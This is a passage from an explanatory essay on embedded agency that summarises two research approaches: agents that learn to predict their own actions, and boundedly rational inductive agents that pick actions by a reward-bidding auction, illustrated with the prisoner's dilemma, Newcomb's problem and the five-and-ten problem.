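Many decisions are still easy to foresee. Most people know without deliberating that they would refuse a glass of poison. The argument also doesn't rule out prediction by others, since an observer with a faster computer could run the decider's whole program and keep the result secret. But it does suggest that when an agent faces a hard choice, the second part of its forecast will often stay uncertain until it acts.

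### Agents that learn to predict themselves

If an agent can't calculate its own behaviour in advance, it can still learn to predict it from experience. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe an agent that learns about itself and its surroundings together. Each of its hypotheses is a whole *universe*, which gives probabilities both for what the agent will do next and for what it will then observe. The forecast of the next action is

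ρ(action) = Σ w(λ) × λ(action),

where w(λ) is the present probability of universe λ, and λ(action) is the probability that λ gives to the action. With two universes of probability 0.7 and 0.3, this is the calculation that gave 0.69. The agent updates w by Bayes' theorem after each observation and also after each of its own actions.

The agent therefore treats its own actions as evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, against an opponent that may be a copy of itself. It assigns a probability of 45% to both players cooperating, 45% to both defecting, and 5% to each of the mixed outcomes. If it cooperates, the chance that the opponent does too is 0.45/0.50, or 90%, so it expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points. If it defects, the chance that the opponent cooperates is 10%, so it expects 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 points. It cooperates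 because that has the higher expected score. An agent that kept its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the opponent would put the chance of the opponent cooperating at 50% in either case. It would expect 1 point from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it would defect.

Philosophers who favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem will reject this reasoning, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues adopt it partly because it opens new ways to cooperate and partly because it resembles how current AI models predict sequences of actions and observations.

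The agent can also use its predictions about itself to plan. In the simplest version, it compares its possible next actions, assuming it will afterwards behave as it predicts. These predictions are poor at first. But as the agent learns that it regularly chooses the better action, it predicts that it will keep choosing well, so it effectively plans further ahead. Under additional assumptions, its planning comes to match planning with no limit on how far ahead the agent looks.

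The main theorem assumes that the agent's prior gives the true universe positive probability. This is the grain-of-truth condition again, except that the universe now includes the agent itself. The agent's forecasts of the whole future, including its own behaviour, then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The total expected error over all time, measured in bits, is at most −log₂ w(λ), where w(λ) is the prior probability of the true universe λ. For example, if that probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total expected error is at most 100 bits.

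The true universe depends on what the agent believes, because its beliefs determine how it acts. Changing its initial probabilities can therefore change what it is trying to learn. Meulemans and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs still exist. Their proof uses an oracle, similar to a reflective oracle, that answers questions about the agent's own predictor.

To avoid the 0/0 problem, Meulemans and colleagues also require a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that the agent never gives zero probability to any possible history or action. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough. Every conditional forecast is then defined, but the cosmic-ray example shows that it can still be bad. The convergence theorem covers only the actions the agent actually takes, so it allows an agent to predict its own life perfectly, take the five dollars every day, and go on believing that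 the ten would bring it nothing. Meulemans and colleagues therefore prove only that, in repeated games, their agents come close to acting optimally given their own beliefs. They need further conditions to show that the agents do well given the true facts.

No program can run the full method. It also requires all the agents to share one oracle, whose answers already make their predictions about one another consistent. The researchers acknowledge any practical version would probably lack the grain of truth, and they don't know how much of the benefit would remain. They also leave open how an agent could safely rewrite its own code.

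### Testing promises of reward

Oesterheld and colleagues take a different approach, in which the agent needs no model of itself. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. For each one, it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't cover what rewards the other options would have given, so the agent never has to work out what would happen if it took an action it won't take.

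The agent has a collection of *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for taking it. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions.

The agent must not overestimate, so the average of its estimates minus its rewards must not stay above zero in the long run.

It must also have good reason to reject any hypothesis that keeps promising more than its own estimate. It has to test such a hypothesis again and again by following its advice, and the running total

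Σ (reward received − reward promised)

over those tests must fall without limit as the agent goes on rejecting it.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one hypothesis is to take the half point and expect 0.5. This estimate is always correct, so the hypothesis's total stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. After some round, the agent's estimates are therefore never below 0.5. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 0.5. The gamble gives no reward whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the half point in all but a vanishing share of rounds. It does so without learning what reward the gamble would have given in those rounds.

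The same argument solves a repeated five-and-ten problem in which ten dollars is a reward of 1 and five dollars is a reward of 0.5. The hypothesis "take the 10 and expect 1" is always accurate, so the agent learns to take the 10. In some round, the agent may have a valid proof that "if I take the 5, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the 10, I get 0 dollars", but a hypothesis based on that proof can predict only 0.5 for taking the 5, so it loses to the hypothesis that predicts 1.

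Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. In every round, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so none stays out of the auction for good, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

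Suppose hypothesis 1 always recommends the gamble and predicts a reward of 1, while hypothesis 2 recommends the half point and predicts 0.5. By round 4, hypothesis 2 has enough money to bid 0.5, and it never loses money by doing so. Hypothesis 1 must then bid at least 0.5 to win, and it loses its whole bid each time it wins. Its allowance over the first million rounds totals about 14.4, so it can win at most about 30 times in those rounds.

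The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. It also handles bets on logical facts. If the reward for one option is a digit of pi that no fast program can predict, the agent learns to earn at least the average value of such digits. It also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The earlier agent failed there because it experimented at random, and the predictor couldn't foresee its experiments. This agent chooses its experiments by a fixed rule, so a predictor that reads its code can foresee them too.

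When two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, they may learn to cooperate even though each considers only the present round. But the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, because it allows almost any outcome in which both get more than they could guarantee for themselves.

The conditions apply only in the long run, so they don't limit how badly the agent can choose in any one round. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell a reasoner with limited time how to approach every problem, such as what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. Their agent also ignores how its current choice affects later decisions. Its repeated testing is therefore risky where one bad choice can do lasting damage, because a hypothesis that keeps predicting high rewards for a dangerous option can win the auction again whenever its allowance has built up.
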